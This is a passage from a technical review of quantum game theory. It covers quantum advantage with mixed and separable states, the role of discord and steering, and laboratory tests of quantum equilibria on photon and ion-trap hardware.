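Banik and colleagues call a quantum strategy advantageous if at least one player earns more than in a given classical equilibrium and none earns less. They look for the advantageous strategy with the highest total payoff. When entanglement is very weak, Bob earns less than his classical payoff unless the scale $\eta$ is large enough. He gains only when $\theta$ exceeds about 0.12 radians at $\eta=16$, or 0.03 at $\eta=256$. The threshold is roughly $1/(2\sqrt\eta)$, so Bob can gain with any entangled pair if $\eta$ is large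 enough.

This definition does not require the quantum strategy to be an equilibrium, and it usually isn't one. Bob's payoff includes the term $n/16$, so unless the pair is maximally entangled, he gains by turning his type-0 measurement slightly towards $Z$, though only by about 0.0001 in the example. Deleting $n$ from both payoff formulas removes this incentive. The total payoff stays the same, Bob's measurements become best replies, and for large enough $\eta$ both players still earn more than in the best classical equilibrium.

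### Mixed states

Real sources emit mixtures, and some entangled mixtures cannot win the CHSH game more often than classical players. Das and Chowdhury (2018), in *Social Advantage with Mixed Entangled States*, chose such a state:

$$\rho=0.85\,|\Phi\rangle\langle\Phi|+0.15\,|01\rangle\langle01|,\qquad|\Phi\rangle=\frac{2|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt5}.$$

The mixed state violates a different Bell inequality, I3322, which has three questions per player and two answers to each. The game's total payoff is a constant plus a multiple of the I3322 expression. Classical players can earn at most $15/27$, while players who share the state earn $15.08/27$, about half a percent more.

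Das and Chowdhury claim a quantum advantage because Alice gets $6.04/27$ and Bob $9.04/27$, compared with $6/27$ and $9/27$ in some classical equilibria. Other classical equilibria split the same total as $7/27$ and $8/27$, or as $5/27$ and $10/27$, so each player has a classical equilibrium they would prefer to the quantum outcome. Das and Chowdhury do not test whether the quantum strategy is stable. It is unstable because Bob can raise his payoff to $9.18/27$ by always answering 1 to his third question.

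Both states do support genuine equilibria in simpler games. If a state violates any Bell inequality, the organiser can create a common-interest game by paying both players the same amount according to that inequality. When the players use the measurements that maximise this shared payoff, neither can gain by deviating. Conversely, a state that violates no Bell inequality cannot raise welfare in a common-interest game. This excludes all separable states and, as Wang and colleagues note, some very mixed entangled ones.

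If the players' interests conflict, they need correlated advice that also gives no one a reason to deviate. Quantum states can sometimes help by hiding information that classical advice would have to reveal.

### A game that punishes predictability

Wang and colleagues use this difference to obtain an advantage without entanglement. They start from a two-player common-interest game in which a referee draws questions $x$ and $y$ independently, with probabilities $p(x)$ and $q(y)$. The players answer $a$ and $b$ and each earn $V(a,b,x,y)$, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

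In the new game, whose CHSH version appeared earlier, Alice announces both $x$ and $a$, while Bob receives $y$, answers $b$ and submits a guess $\hat x$ of Alice's question. The payoffs are

$$u_A=V-2\Lambda W_{x,\hat x},\qquad u_B=V+\Lambda W_{x,\hat x},$$

where $\Lambda>0$ sets the stakes of the guessing game and

$$W_{x,\hat x}=\begin{cases}(k-1)/p(x)^2&\text{if }\hat x=x,\\-1/\big(p(x)\,p(\hat x)\big)&\text{if }\hat x\ne x,\end{cases}$$

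with $k$ the number of possible questions for Alice.

With these amounts, either player can make the side payment average zero by drawing from $p$. But if Alice's question follows any other distribution $p'$, Bob earns a positive amount on average by drawing his guess from $p'$ too. So Alice has a strong reason to draw her question from $p$, as the referee would have, and to keep it unpredictable. The common payoff $V$, however, requires Bob to coordinate with her.

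### Four qubit states instead of an entangled pair

For the CHSH game, $x$ and $y$ are fair bits and $W$ is $+4$ for a correct guess and $-4$ for a wrong one. In the ordinary game, Alice measures her half of an entangled pair after hearing $x$. In the new game nobody asks her a question, so an adviser can choose $x$ at random, make her measurement in advance and send her a note with $x$ and $a$. Bob's qubit is then in one of four known states. The adviser can skip the entangled pair and prepare that state directly:

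| Alice's note $(x,a)$ | Bob's qubit | Winning $b$ if $y=0$ | Winning $b$ if $y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $\lvert0\rangle$ | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | $\lvert1\rangle$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | $(\lvert0\rangle+\lvert1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | $(\lvert0\rangle-\lvert1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 0 |

These are the four signals of BB84, the method for distributing secret keys that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984. The joint state of note and qubit is

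$$\omega=\frac14\sum_{x,a}|x,a\rangle\langle x,a|\otimes|\varphi_{a|x}\rangle\langle\varphi_{a|x}|,$$

where $|\varphi_{a|x}\rangle$ is the qubit state in the table. This formula has exactly the form that defines a separable state.

Bob's best measurement depends on the difference between the projectors for the states where he should answer 0 and the projectors for those where he should answer 1. This difference is proportional to $Z+X$ for $y=0$ and to $Z-X$ for $y=1$. His best measurements are therefore the usual ones for CHSH, and they give the winning answer with probability 0.854 for either type.

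The qubit carries no information about $x$. If $x=0$, Bob receives $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ with equal probability, which gives the density matrix $\tfrac12\mathbb 1$. The two states for $x=1$ average to the same matrix, so no measurement can distinguish the two cases. Bob can do no better than guess at random, and because he guesses at random, Alice cannot profit from the side payment. As shown earlier, announcing anything other than her note would also reduce her chance of winning the common point. The advice is therefore a quantum equilibrium for every $\Lambda$. Each player's expected payoff is 0.854, and so is the welfare.

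### What classical advice gives away

Bob's right answers for his two types, $a$ and $a\oplus x$, together reveal Alice's secret $x$. The qubit lets him obtain either bit fairly reliably, but measuring for one disturbs the state, so he can't then measure for the other.

Classical advice must include an answer for each type, $f(0)$ and $f(1)$, and Bob can read both. When their sum differs from $x$, exactly one answer is right. If the sum equals $x$ with probability $r$, the players therefore win with probability at most $(1+r)/2$. Matching the quantum winning probability of 0.854 requires $r\ge0.707$, so Bob could use the sum to guess Alice's question correctly at least 71% of the time.

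How much leaking Alice will tolerate depends on the stakes. Write Bob's chance of guessing correctly as $(1+\delta)/2$, and let $V$ now stand for the players' chance of winning the common point. Alice expects $V-8\Lambda\delta$ if she follows the advice. She could instead announce the other question with a random answer, which wins half the time and reverses the side payment. Obedience therefore requires

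$$V-8\Lambda\delta\ge\tfrac12+8\Lambda\delta.$$

The winning probability is at most $\tfrac34+\tfrac\delta4$, so for $\Lambda>1/32$ the leak can be no larger than $\delta=1/(64\Lambda-1)$. Up to $\Lambda=1/32$, the fully predictable plan described earlier is best, with welfare $1-2\Lambda$. Between $1/32$ and $1/8$ the best classical welfare is

$$\frac34+\frac{1-8\Lambda}{4(64\Lambda-1)}.$$

An adviser reaches this value by drawing Alice's $x$ and $a$ at random and giving Bob two right answers with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. Otherwise Bob gets one right and one wrong answer, in random order. At $\Lambda=1/8$ the welfare reaches 3/4 and stays there.

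| $\Lambda$ | $1-2\Lambda$ | Best classical welfare | Separable quantum state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.854 |
| 0.031 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.854 |
| 0.041 | 0.918 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 0.063 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.854 |
| 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.854 |

Beyond $\Lambda=1/32$, the line $1-2\Lambda$ is only an upper limit for classical advice. The separable state therefore overtakes classical advice at about $\Lambda=0.041$, before it crosses the line at 0.073.

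### The general proof

The argument for other two-player games is similar. Let $\beta$ be the highest classical payoff in the original game, and let $p_f(x)$ be the probability of question $x$ once Bob has seen the classical advice $f$.

1. Suppose that $p_f=p$ for every $f$, so that the advice reveals nothing. The players could then use $f$ as shared randomness in the original game, with Alice choosing $a$ according to $x$ and $f$. Their common payoff could not exceed $\beta$.
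2. To do better than $\beta$, the advice must therefore make some questions more or less likely in Bob's eyes.
3. Bob can exploit this by drawing his guess from $p_f$ instead of $p$, which gives him a positive side payment on average.
4. If the stakes are high enough, a substantial leak would push Alice's payoff below zero. She can avoid this by ignoring her advice and drawing $x$ from $p$. In equilibrium the leak must therefore be small, and welfare can exceed $\beta$ only slightly.

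The first step does not apply to a quantum state, because Bob's part of an entangled state, averaged over Alice's answers, is the same for every $x$. The calculation is the same one that shows entanglement cannot carry a message. Quantum welfare therefore stays at 1 in games built from pseudo-telepathy games, no matter how high the stakes are.

In their numerical examples, Wang and colleagues saw that classical welfare reached $\beta$ at a finite $\Lambda$, and they asked whether this always happens. For two players it does, and their own estimates are enough to prove it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between $p_f$ and $p$, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Leaking raises the common payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. With $p_{\max}$ the largest of the probabilities $p(x)$, Bob's best guesses make $W$ average at least

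$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\max}^2}\cdot\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Social welfare falls by $\Lambda$ times half of this amount. Once $\Lambda$ reaches $2p_{\max}^2(1-1/k)$, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so classical welfare cannot exceed $\beta$. For CHSH this gives $\Lambda=1/4$, which is sufficient but twice the true threshold.

### The magic square and a failed three-player version

Wang and colleagues also apply the construction to a version of the magic square game in which Alice fills in a row and Bob a column, which classical players win with probability at most 8/9. In the new game, Alice announces one of the three rows and its contents. Bob gains $18\Lambda$ if he guesses the row correctly and loses $9\Lambda$ if he doesn't, while Alice loses $36\Lambda$ if he is right and gains $18\Lambda$ if he is wrong. The adviser sends Bob two qubits in one of twelve states, four for each row.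 For one of the rows, his two qubits are entangled with each other, but they are never entangled with anything Alice holds. Quantum welfare is 1, and by the estimate above, classical welfare is at most 8/9 once $\Lambda$ reaches $4/27\approx0.15$.

The three-player example uses the GHZ game, named after Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger, which is the parity game with equal payoffs and different labels. To make the types independent, Wang and colleagues allow all eight combinations and count the four extra ones as automatic wins, which raises the classical limit from 3/4 to 7/8. The first two players then announce their types and answers, and the third receives a type, answers, and guesses what the other two announced. By their three-player theorem, large stakes should keep classical welfare from rising much above 7/8, while a separable quantum state achieves 1.

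The theorem fails for this game because classical players can also reach 1. In the notation of the parity game, suppose an adviser draws $t_1$, $t_2$ and $a_1$ at random, sets $a_2=a_1\oplus t_1t_2$, and tells the third player always to answer 0. The answers must have an odd sum only if all three types are 1. When $t_1=t_2=1$, the sum is odd, so the players win if the third type is 1, and they win automatically if it is 0. Otherwise the sum is even, as every permitted combination then requires. The players therefore win every time, and the third learns nothing about $t_1$ or $t_2$. With random guesses the side payments average zero, so nobody gains by deviating.

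The proof goes wrong where it treats the first two players as one. A single player who knew both types could always win this game without quantum help, so the relevant classical limit is 1 instead of 7/8. In the original game, neither of the first two players knew the other's type, so they could not coordinate this way, but an adviser who chooses both types makes it possible. The two-player results are unaffected.

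### A local correlation outside the classical equilibria

A separable state produces only local correlations, so the advantage in the two-player games may look impossible. Shared randomness can reproduce the quantum table in the CHSH version because Alice has no type. An adviser draws Alice's note, then independently draws an answer for each of Bob's types, each right with probability 0.854. But the sum of Bob's two answers equals $x$ whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens 75% of the time. Bob therefore guesses this sum instead of guessing at random, and collects $2\Lambda$ on average. A better choice of errors can lower his success rate to 71%, the minimum found above, which is still higher than the 50% he would get by guessing at random.

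The table is a classical correlated equilibrium only if the players could see at least one of the lists of instructions that produce it and still have no reason to deviate. No list meets that condition here. The qubit does support the table, so the example shows that the first two of the eleven equilibrium notions described earlier, equilibria from shared randomness and equilibria from separable states, are different.

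Wang and colleagues present this as the first quantum advantage in Bayesian games without entanglement. *Quantum Locality in Game Strategy* had already reported that separable states could beat classical resources in a two-player, non-zero-sum game. The newer proof is specific to Bayesian games and compares the quantum state with every classical correlated equilibrium.

### Discord or steering

If entanglement is unnecessary, some weaker property must account for the advantage. One candidate is *quantum discord*, the part of the correlation between two systems that is lost when somebody measures one of them:

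$$D=I(A{:}B)-\max_M I(A{:}M),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $M$ stands for the result of a measurement on $B$. In the CHSH version, Alice's note and Bob's qubit have 1 bit of mutual information, but no measurement of the qubit yields more than half a bit about the note. The discord is therefore half a bit. It is zero if the measurement is on Alice's side, because reading a note does not disturb it.

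In *Quantum advantage beyond entanglement in Bayesian game theory*, Lowe (2023) proposed discord as a source of advantage. Lowe's game is a common-interest version of CHSH in which the players gain 1 for a win and lose 1 otherwise. They share two spins, which either both point up or both point in another direction, with equal probability. If the players may measure only at angles between 0 and 90°, the best such mixture gives them an average payoff of 0.302, compared with 0.25 when both spins always point up.

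The restriction produces this result by stopping a player from simply reversing an answer. Without it, classical players earn 0.5, and Lowe acknowledges that no separable state can beat that figure in a common-interest game. A follow-up, *Linking quantum discord with Bayesian game theory* (Lowe, 2024), rewrites the CHSH payoff to include a quantity that can reveal discord. This is an algebraic identity and doesn't show that more discord means a higher payoff. The paper also leaves out games with opposed players, where separable states turned out to help.

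Wei and Zhang (2015), in *Quantum game players can have advantage without discord*, reach a different conclusion because the advantage they study is a profitable deviation from an equilibrium. In their zero-sum games, one player has a quantum computer and the other can only measure in the reference basis. The players share a state that would be a fair equilibrium if both were classical. In one example with a separable state, the quantum player raises their chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. When each player has two strategies, such a gain requires discord, but with three or more it can occur without any. The shared state may be classical in a basis that only the quantum player can measure. This advantage cannot raise social welfare, which is constant in a zero-sum game.

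A quantum advantage in equilibrium welfare requires some discord. A state with no discord on either side is diagonal in a product of local bases, so it amounts to shared randomness, and measuring it in any other way only adds noise. Wang and colleagues find it "far-fetched" that discord alone should be enough, and suggest looking at *steering*. When Alice measures half of an entangled pair, her choice of $x$ determines which set of states Bob's half may end up in. Steering means that these sets can't all be explained together by assuming that Bob's half already had a definite, possibly unknown, state before she chose. The BB84 signals have this property when grouped by $x$, although the adviser can prepare them without entanglement.

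Wang and colleagues think steering is also necessary, but they do not prove it, and they do not know whether it is sufficient. Their construction requires more than steering, because the entangled state and measurements that would generate Bob's signals must violate a Bell inequality for some choice of Bob's measurements. Some steerable sets of states never lead to such a violation. It is not known whether another kind of game could use these sets, or could use states with discord but no steering.

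### Purpose-built games

Each of Wang and colleagues' games contains a disguised Bell test, and they anticipate the objection that this is cheating. They reply that the types, actions and payoffs have changed enough that a quite different state can serve as advice. They also ask whether anyone can find a "real-world" game that has the same property without having been designed to have it.

One artificial feature turns out not to matter. Alice loses twice what Bob gains from a correct guess, so half her fine disappears, and this lowers the welfare of classical players who leak information. Suppose instead that she pays him exactly what he receives. The same calculation as before then gives a best classical welfare of

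$$\frac34+\frac{1}{4(32\Lambda-1)}\qquad\text{for }\Lambda\ge\tfrac1{16}.$$

This stays above 3/4, but it drops below the quantum value of 0.854 once $\Lambda$ exceeds about 0.107. At that threshold, Alice gets about 0.85 points less when she is guessed correctly than when she is guessed incorrectly, which is nearly the value of the common point.

The conflict over Alice's secret is harder to do without. A natural example would need one person whose choice must stay unpredictable and a second person who must coordinate with that choice but would profit from predicting it. The stakes would have to be high enough that no classical adviser could safely tell the second person in advance what to do in every situation.

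## Running such games on real devices

To test a quantum equilibrium in the laboratory, experimenters must measure both what players earn by following the strategy and what each could earn by deviating from it. Most have measured only what players earn by following it. Their results show that existing devices can produce payoffs above the classical limit, but they usually rely on theory to claim that no player would gain by deviating.

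### Photons

Pappa and colleagues played their own game with a commercial source of photon pairs entangled in polarisation. A rotating waveplate and a filter in each photon's path set the measurement for each type. The state had a fidelity of 0.925 with $|\phi^+\rangle$, where 1 is a perfect match, and the CHSH value $S$ was 2.645, compared with the ideal 2.828. Alice earned 0.621 and Bob 0.625. Their total of 1.246 is above the classical limit of 1.125 and below the ideal 1.28.

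No player in this experiment tried to deviate, and the stability calculation assumed the ideal state. The strategy would also be stable with the experiment's imperfect source if the source's errors act like *white noise*, which replaces the shared state with completely random qubits in some fraction of rounds. Such noise only reduces the observable's coefficient in Alice's difference operators, from 1.06 to about 0.99. Her preference for answering 0 contributes at most 0.5, so she still does best by measuring as prescribed.

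Lost photons are a bigger problem. The payoffs include only rounds in which both detectors registered a photon, and they are corrected for accidental coincidences, though the uncorrected payoffs also beat the classical limit. In a real game, a player whose photon is lost still has to answer. Suppose that such players answer 0 and that each player detects their photon with probability $\eta$. The CHSH value then falls from $S$ to $\eta^2S+2(1-\eta)^2$, which exceeds 2 only if $\eta>4/(S+2)$. With this source, each player would have to detect more than 86% of their photons.

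### An experiment that solved for the equilibria

*Demonstration of Bayesian quantum game on an ion trap quantum computer* (Solmeyer, Linke and colleagues, 2018) measured deviations using the scheme of Eisert and colleagues, including its final joint operation. Player A faces one of two types of opponent without knowing which. Each player either leaves their qubit alone or applies one of the three Pauli matrices.

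A pair of players has 16 combinations of moves. Solmeyer and colleagues ran all of them on a computer with five trapped ions, using two ions as the players' qubits and three to run eight combinations at once. They repeated each circuit about 30,000 times at each level of entanglement. Afterwards, they assigned the opponent's type by sorting the data at random into two groups. They worked out every player's best replies from the measured payoffs and used those replies to find the equilibria.

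Noise changed the equilibria as well as the payoffs. At one low level of entanglement, the data contained an equilibrium where theory predicts none, and the type probabilities at which one equilibrium replaces another shifted slightly. Solmeyer and colleagues counted a move as a best reply if its payoff was within 0.1 of the maximum, in a game with payoffs up to 11. Without this tolerance, noise would have made one of several nearly equal replies look best, and almost no equilibria would have remained.

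This is the most complete equilibrium test among these experiments, but it covers only four moves per player, and the qubits return for a joint operation before payoffs are assigned. It therefore doesn't show that shared entanglement improves an equilibrium of a game with unchanged rules.

### Up to nine players on one chip

Díaz Agreda, Andrade Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Implementation of the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma on NISQ Hardware*, ran a game with two to nine players on an IBM processor. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives 2 and the volunteers split a cost of 1. If nobody does, everyone gets nothing. The quantum version again uses moves followed by a joint operation. All players made their equilibrium move in every run, so the experiment did not test what happens when a player deviates.

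With nine players, the average payoff was 1.69, compared with 1.89 for the ideal quantum case and 1.42 for the classical equilibrium in which all players volunteer with the same probability. Díaz Agreda and colleagues attribute the robustness of this advantage to the payoffs rather than quantum mechanics, since every outcome with at least one volunteer gives a high payoff.

Volunteers share a total cost of 1 however many there are, so the average payoff of $N$ players is $2-1/N$ whenever at least one volunteers. Nine players who each toss a coin would average 1.885, more than the quantum computer delivered. Coin tossing is not stable, but drawing lots to choose a single volunteer is. The chosen player would get 0 instead of 1 by refusing, and anyone else who volunteered would only take on part of the cost. The lottery gives every player an expected payoff of 1.89, the same as the ideal quantum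 strategy, so this game offers no quantum gain in welfare over shared randomness.

Single processors have also run common-interest games in which quantum players can do better than classical ones. *More entropy from shorter experiments using polytope approximations to the quantum set* (2025) reports 40,000 rounds of a three-party Bell test on a Quantinuum ion computer, with results that correspond to winning the parity game 99% of the time. In *Nonlocal Games as Cross-Platform Quantum Benchmarks* (2026), one of four ion processors won a graph-colouring game in 98.2% of rounds, against a classical maximum of 97.7%. The margin of about 0.5 percentage points is less than twice the stated uncertainty of 0.3. Using qubits on one chip as the players can test the chip, but it doesn't show that separate players could coordinate this way.

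### Players in separate places

In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game*, Drmota, Main and colleagues (2024) used two entangled ions, in separate traps about 2 metres apart, to play a common-interest game. A referee asks Alice and Bob each about one seat at a round table with an odd number $n$ of seats, and each names one of two colours. Their colours must match if the referee asks about the same seat and differ if the seats are neighbours. Classical players fail on at least one of the $2n$ possible questions, so for $n=3$ they win at most 83.3% of rounds, while ideal quantum players win 93.3%.

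Over 101,000 rounds with various table sizes, the ions won at about 98% of the ideal rate and beat the classical limit for tables of up to 19 seats. The referee chose new questions at random for every round, and the results include every round. Drmota and colleagues said that entanglement between three separate systems was not yet good enough for the three-player game.

Two experiments published in June 2026 each prepared the entangled state of the parity game, up to local rotations, and measured the quantity $M$, which determines the players' winning rate, $\tfrac12+M/8$. Classical players cannot exceed $M=2$, which corresponds to a winning rate of 3/4.

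Goetting, Kalakuntla and colleagues (2026), in *Tripartite entanglement of remote atomic qubits*, used three ion traps in a line, with neighbours about 2 metres apart. Each ion emits a photon, and a particular pattern of detections at a central station signals that the ions are entangled. From 735 such events they found $M=3.203\pm0.045$, which corresponds to winning 90% of rounds. Success is rare, at about one entangled triple every ten seconds.

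In *Efficient entanglement of three remote single-atom quantum-network nodes*, Seubert, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) connected single atoms in three laboratories by tens of metres of optical fibre. They measured $M=2.54\pm0.06$, or a winning rate of 82%. Measurements of two of the atoms occasionally gave no answer, which raises the classical limit on $M$ to at most 2.11, still well below the measured value. The atoms could also store the state, which players would need if they received it before learning their types. $M$ was still above 2 after 100 microseconds but not after 200, although the atoms remained entangled.

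Neither team assigned payoffs or looked for profitable deviations. Their data do show what would happen if a player reversed an answer, because this swaps wins and losses. With the ions of Goetting and colleagues, such a player would win only 10% of rounds. The data don't show the effect of a false type, which produces combinations of measurements that the parity game never uses and neither team reports. Goetting and colleagues came closest to testing other measurements when they rotated one ion's measurement direction while keeping the other two fixed. The parity rose and fell along a smooth curve with one peak per turn, as theory predicts, but they used this scan to assess the state and did not repeat it for each question in the game.

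### How noise affects payoffs and stability

Groisman and colleagues derived their equilibrium condition for a perfect state. The following calculation extends it to a noisy one. Suppose that white noise leaves the ideal graph state intact with probability $V$. Since random answers have the right parity half the time, the players win with probability

$$W=V+\frac{1-V}{2}=\frac{1+V}{2}.$$

Each player still answers 0 and 1 equally often when the group wins, so the welfare is $W(v_0+v_1)/2$. For $v_0=v_1$, the classical limit is 3/4 of the payoff for a win in the parity game and 5/6 in the five-player ring games. Entangled players therefore need $V>1/2$ with three players and $V>2/3$ with five. Unequal payoffs make the requirement stricter because they help classical players. The table shows how large $V$ must be for a quantum advantage. In the first ring game with $v_0/v_1=1/2$, only a perfect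 state works, because any noise would make the strategy unstable.

| $v_0/v_1$ | Parity game | First ring game | Second ring game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1/2 | 0.78 | only $V=1$ | no advantage |

For stability, take a player whose device shows 0 and who would prefer to answer 1, because $v_1>v_0$. The player's answer counts towards the parity with probability $p$. Following the advice earns $Wv_0$ on average. Switching pays off if the answer counts and the parity would have been wrong, or if it doesn't count and the group wins anyway. The player therefore follows the advice if

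$$Wv_0\ge\big[p(1-W)+(1-p)W\big]v_1,$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{v_0}{v_1}\ge(1-p)+p\,\frac{1-V}{1+V}.$$

When $V=1$, this is the original condition. The formula also applies to players who hold their qubits and can choose any measurement, because white noise only adds a multiple of $\mathbb 1$ to their difference operators. Lowering $V$ from 1 to 0.8 raises the lower limit on $v_0/v_1$ from 0 to 0.11 in the parity game, from 0.50 to 0.56 in the first ring game and from 0.33 to 0.41 in the second.

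In the parity game, noise thus removes the welfare advantage long before it makes the strategy unstable. Applying the formula for welfare to the measured values of $M$ gives the payoff ratios at which each device would beat the best classical equilibrium:

| Device | $M$ | Winning rate | $v_0/v_1$ with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories (Seubert and colleagues) | 2.54 | 0.82 | 0.72 to 1.20 |
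| Three ion traps (Goetting and colleagues) | 3.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.50 |
| Single Quantinuum chip | 3.93 | 0.99 | 0.27 to 1.95 |
| Ideal state | 4 | 1 | 0.25 to 2 |

With $v_0=1$ and $v_1=2$, the three ion traps would give each player a payoff of about 1.35, compared with the classical 1.33. The difference is only about twice the statistical error. This estimate also assumes that all winning answers are equally likely, which does not follow from the value of $M$ alone.

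### Competing with a trusted mediator

As shown earlier, a mediator who hears all the types can match the payoffs of the always-winning strategy in the parity game, or exceed them by leaking information about types. The mediator needs only an ordinary random number generator, which avoids the noise and lost particles of quantum devices. So entanglement is useful only when the players can't reach such a mediator in time, can't reveal their types to anyone, or can't trust anyone to give honest advice.

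Delay is the strongest of these reasons. In *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*, Ding and Jiang (2024) consider a firm with one server at the New York Stock Exchange's data centre and another at NASDAQ's, 56.3 km away. Light needs 188 microseconds to cover this distance, while the servers may trade within microseconds. A mediator halfway between them wouldn't help, because sending the types there and the advice back would also take 188 microseconds. Each server looks for a sign that two usually correlated stocks have begun to move in opposite directions. The firm wants its servers to place their buy and sell orders in the same sequence if both see the sign and in opposite sequences otherwise, which makes this a CHSH game.

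The hardware isn't ready for this. If a source halfway between the servers sends photons through fibre, too many are lost once each server is more than about 10 km from the source, and here each is 28 km away. Ding and Jiang propose storing entanglement in quantum memories instead, and estimate that a million entangled pairs per second would take about 4,300 memories at each site. The memories would also have to be measured quickly, but Drmota and colleagues needed 550 microseconds to read out an ion, long enough for the servers to simply exchange messages.

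Both servers work for the same firm, so this would not be a game of opposed interests even with better equipment. Ding and Jiang call their scenario a toy model. In one of their examples, with 5% of photons lost, entanglement raises the score from 0.790 to 0.792.

Routing inside a data centre involves shorter distances. In *Quantum Telepathy*, Ding and Xu (2026) describe two transmitters that each have a low or a high data rate and choose between two channels. One channel can carry both transmitters unless both rates are high. The aim is to use as few channels as possible without overloading any, which again gives the CHSH game. Ding and Xu expect an ordinary source of entangled photons, without quantum memories, to be enough at distances of about 100 metres. Entanglement helps only when the transmitters must decide in less than about a microsecond, because if they can wait that long, a central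 scheduler could give them perfect advice.

Ding and Xu add that the transmitters might belong to rival telecommunications firms that want to hide their data rates. But rivals may not share the aim of using few channels. If each firm cares only about avoiding overload, one can always use the first channel and the other the second, so neither needs advice. The game is interesting only if an unshared channel costs the firms money, and the payoffs would then have to include this cost. Ding and Xu leave noncooperative games to future work.

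Auletta and colleagues also use congestion and trade secrets as their examples of advice that hides the players' types. They introduce both before bringing in quantum physics, so the adviser is a mediator who learns every player's type and promises to keep it secret. A shared quantum state removes the need for this promise, because whoever prepares it never learns the types. Players lose this protection if they instead send their types to a central quantum device, which Groisman and colleagues treat as equivalent to sharing a state because it produces the same answers.

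Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, is a classical alternative to entanglement. It lets players work out the advice by exchanging encrypted messages, without revealing their types to each other. This takes time and usually depends on assumptions about what an attacker can compute or how many participants are honest. But companies planning a product launch have plenty of time, so entanglement would have to compete with this method as well as with a mediator.

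The players' actions may also reveal their types. In the parity game, if the strategy always wins, an odd number of 1s among the answers shows that all three players had type 1. Once three companies' products are on the market, each company can count the 1s. Neither a quantum state nor a mediator who keeps the types secret can prevent this, because the winning condition links the answers to the types.

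Players also need to trust the advice. They can check a source of entangled particles by comparing their answers over many rounds. If they count every round and can't communicate during a round, a winning rate reliably above 3/4 in the parity game rules out a source that only hands out prepared answers. The same check would show that a mediator gives good advice, but not that the mediator keeps the players' types secret. Separable states are easier to supply, but in the games of Wang and colleagues, the adviser chooses Alice's secret for her, and she has to trust the adviser not to reveal it to Bob.
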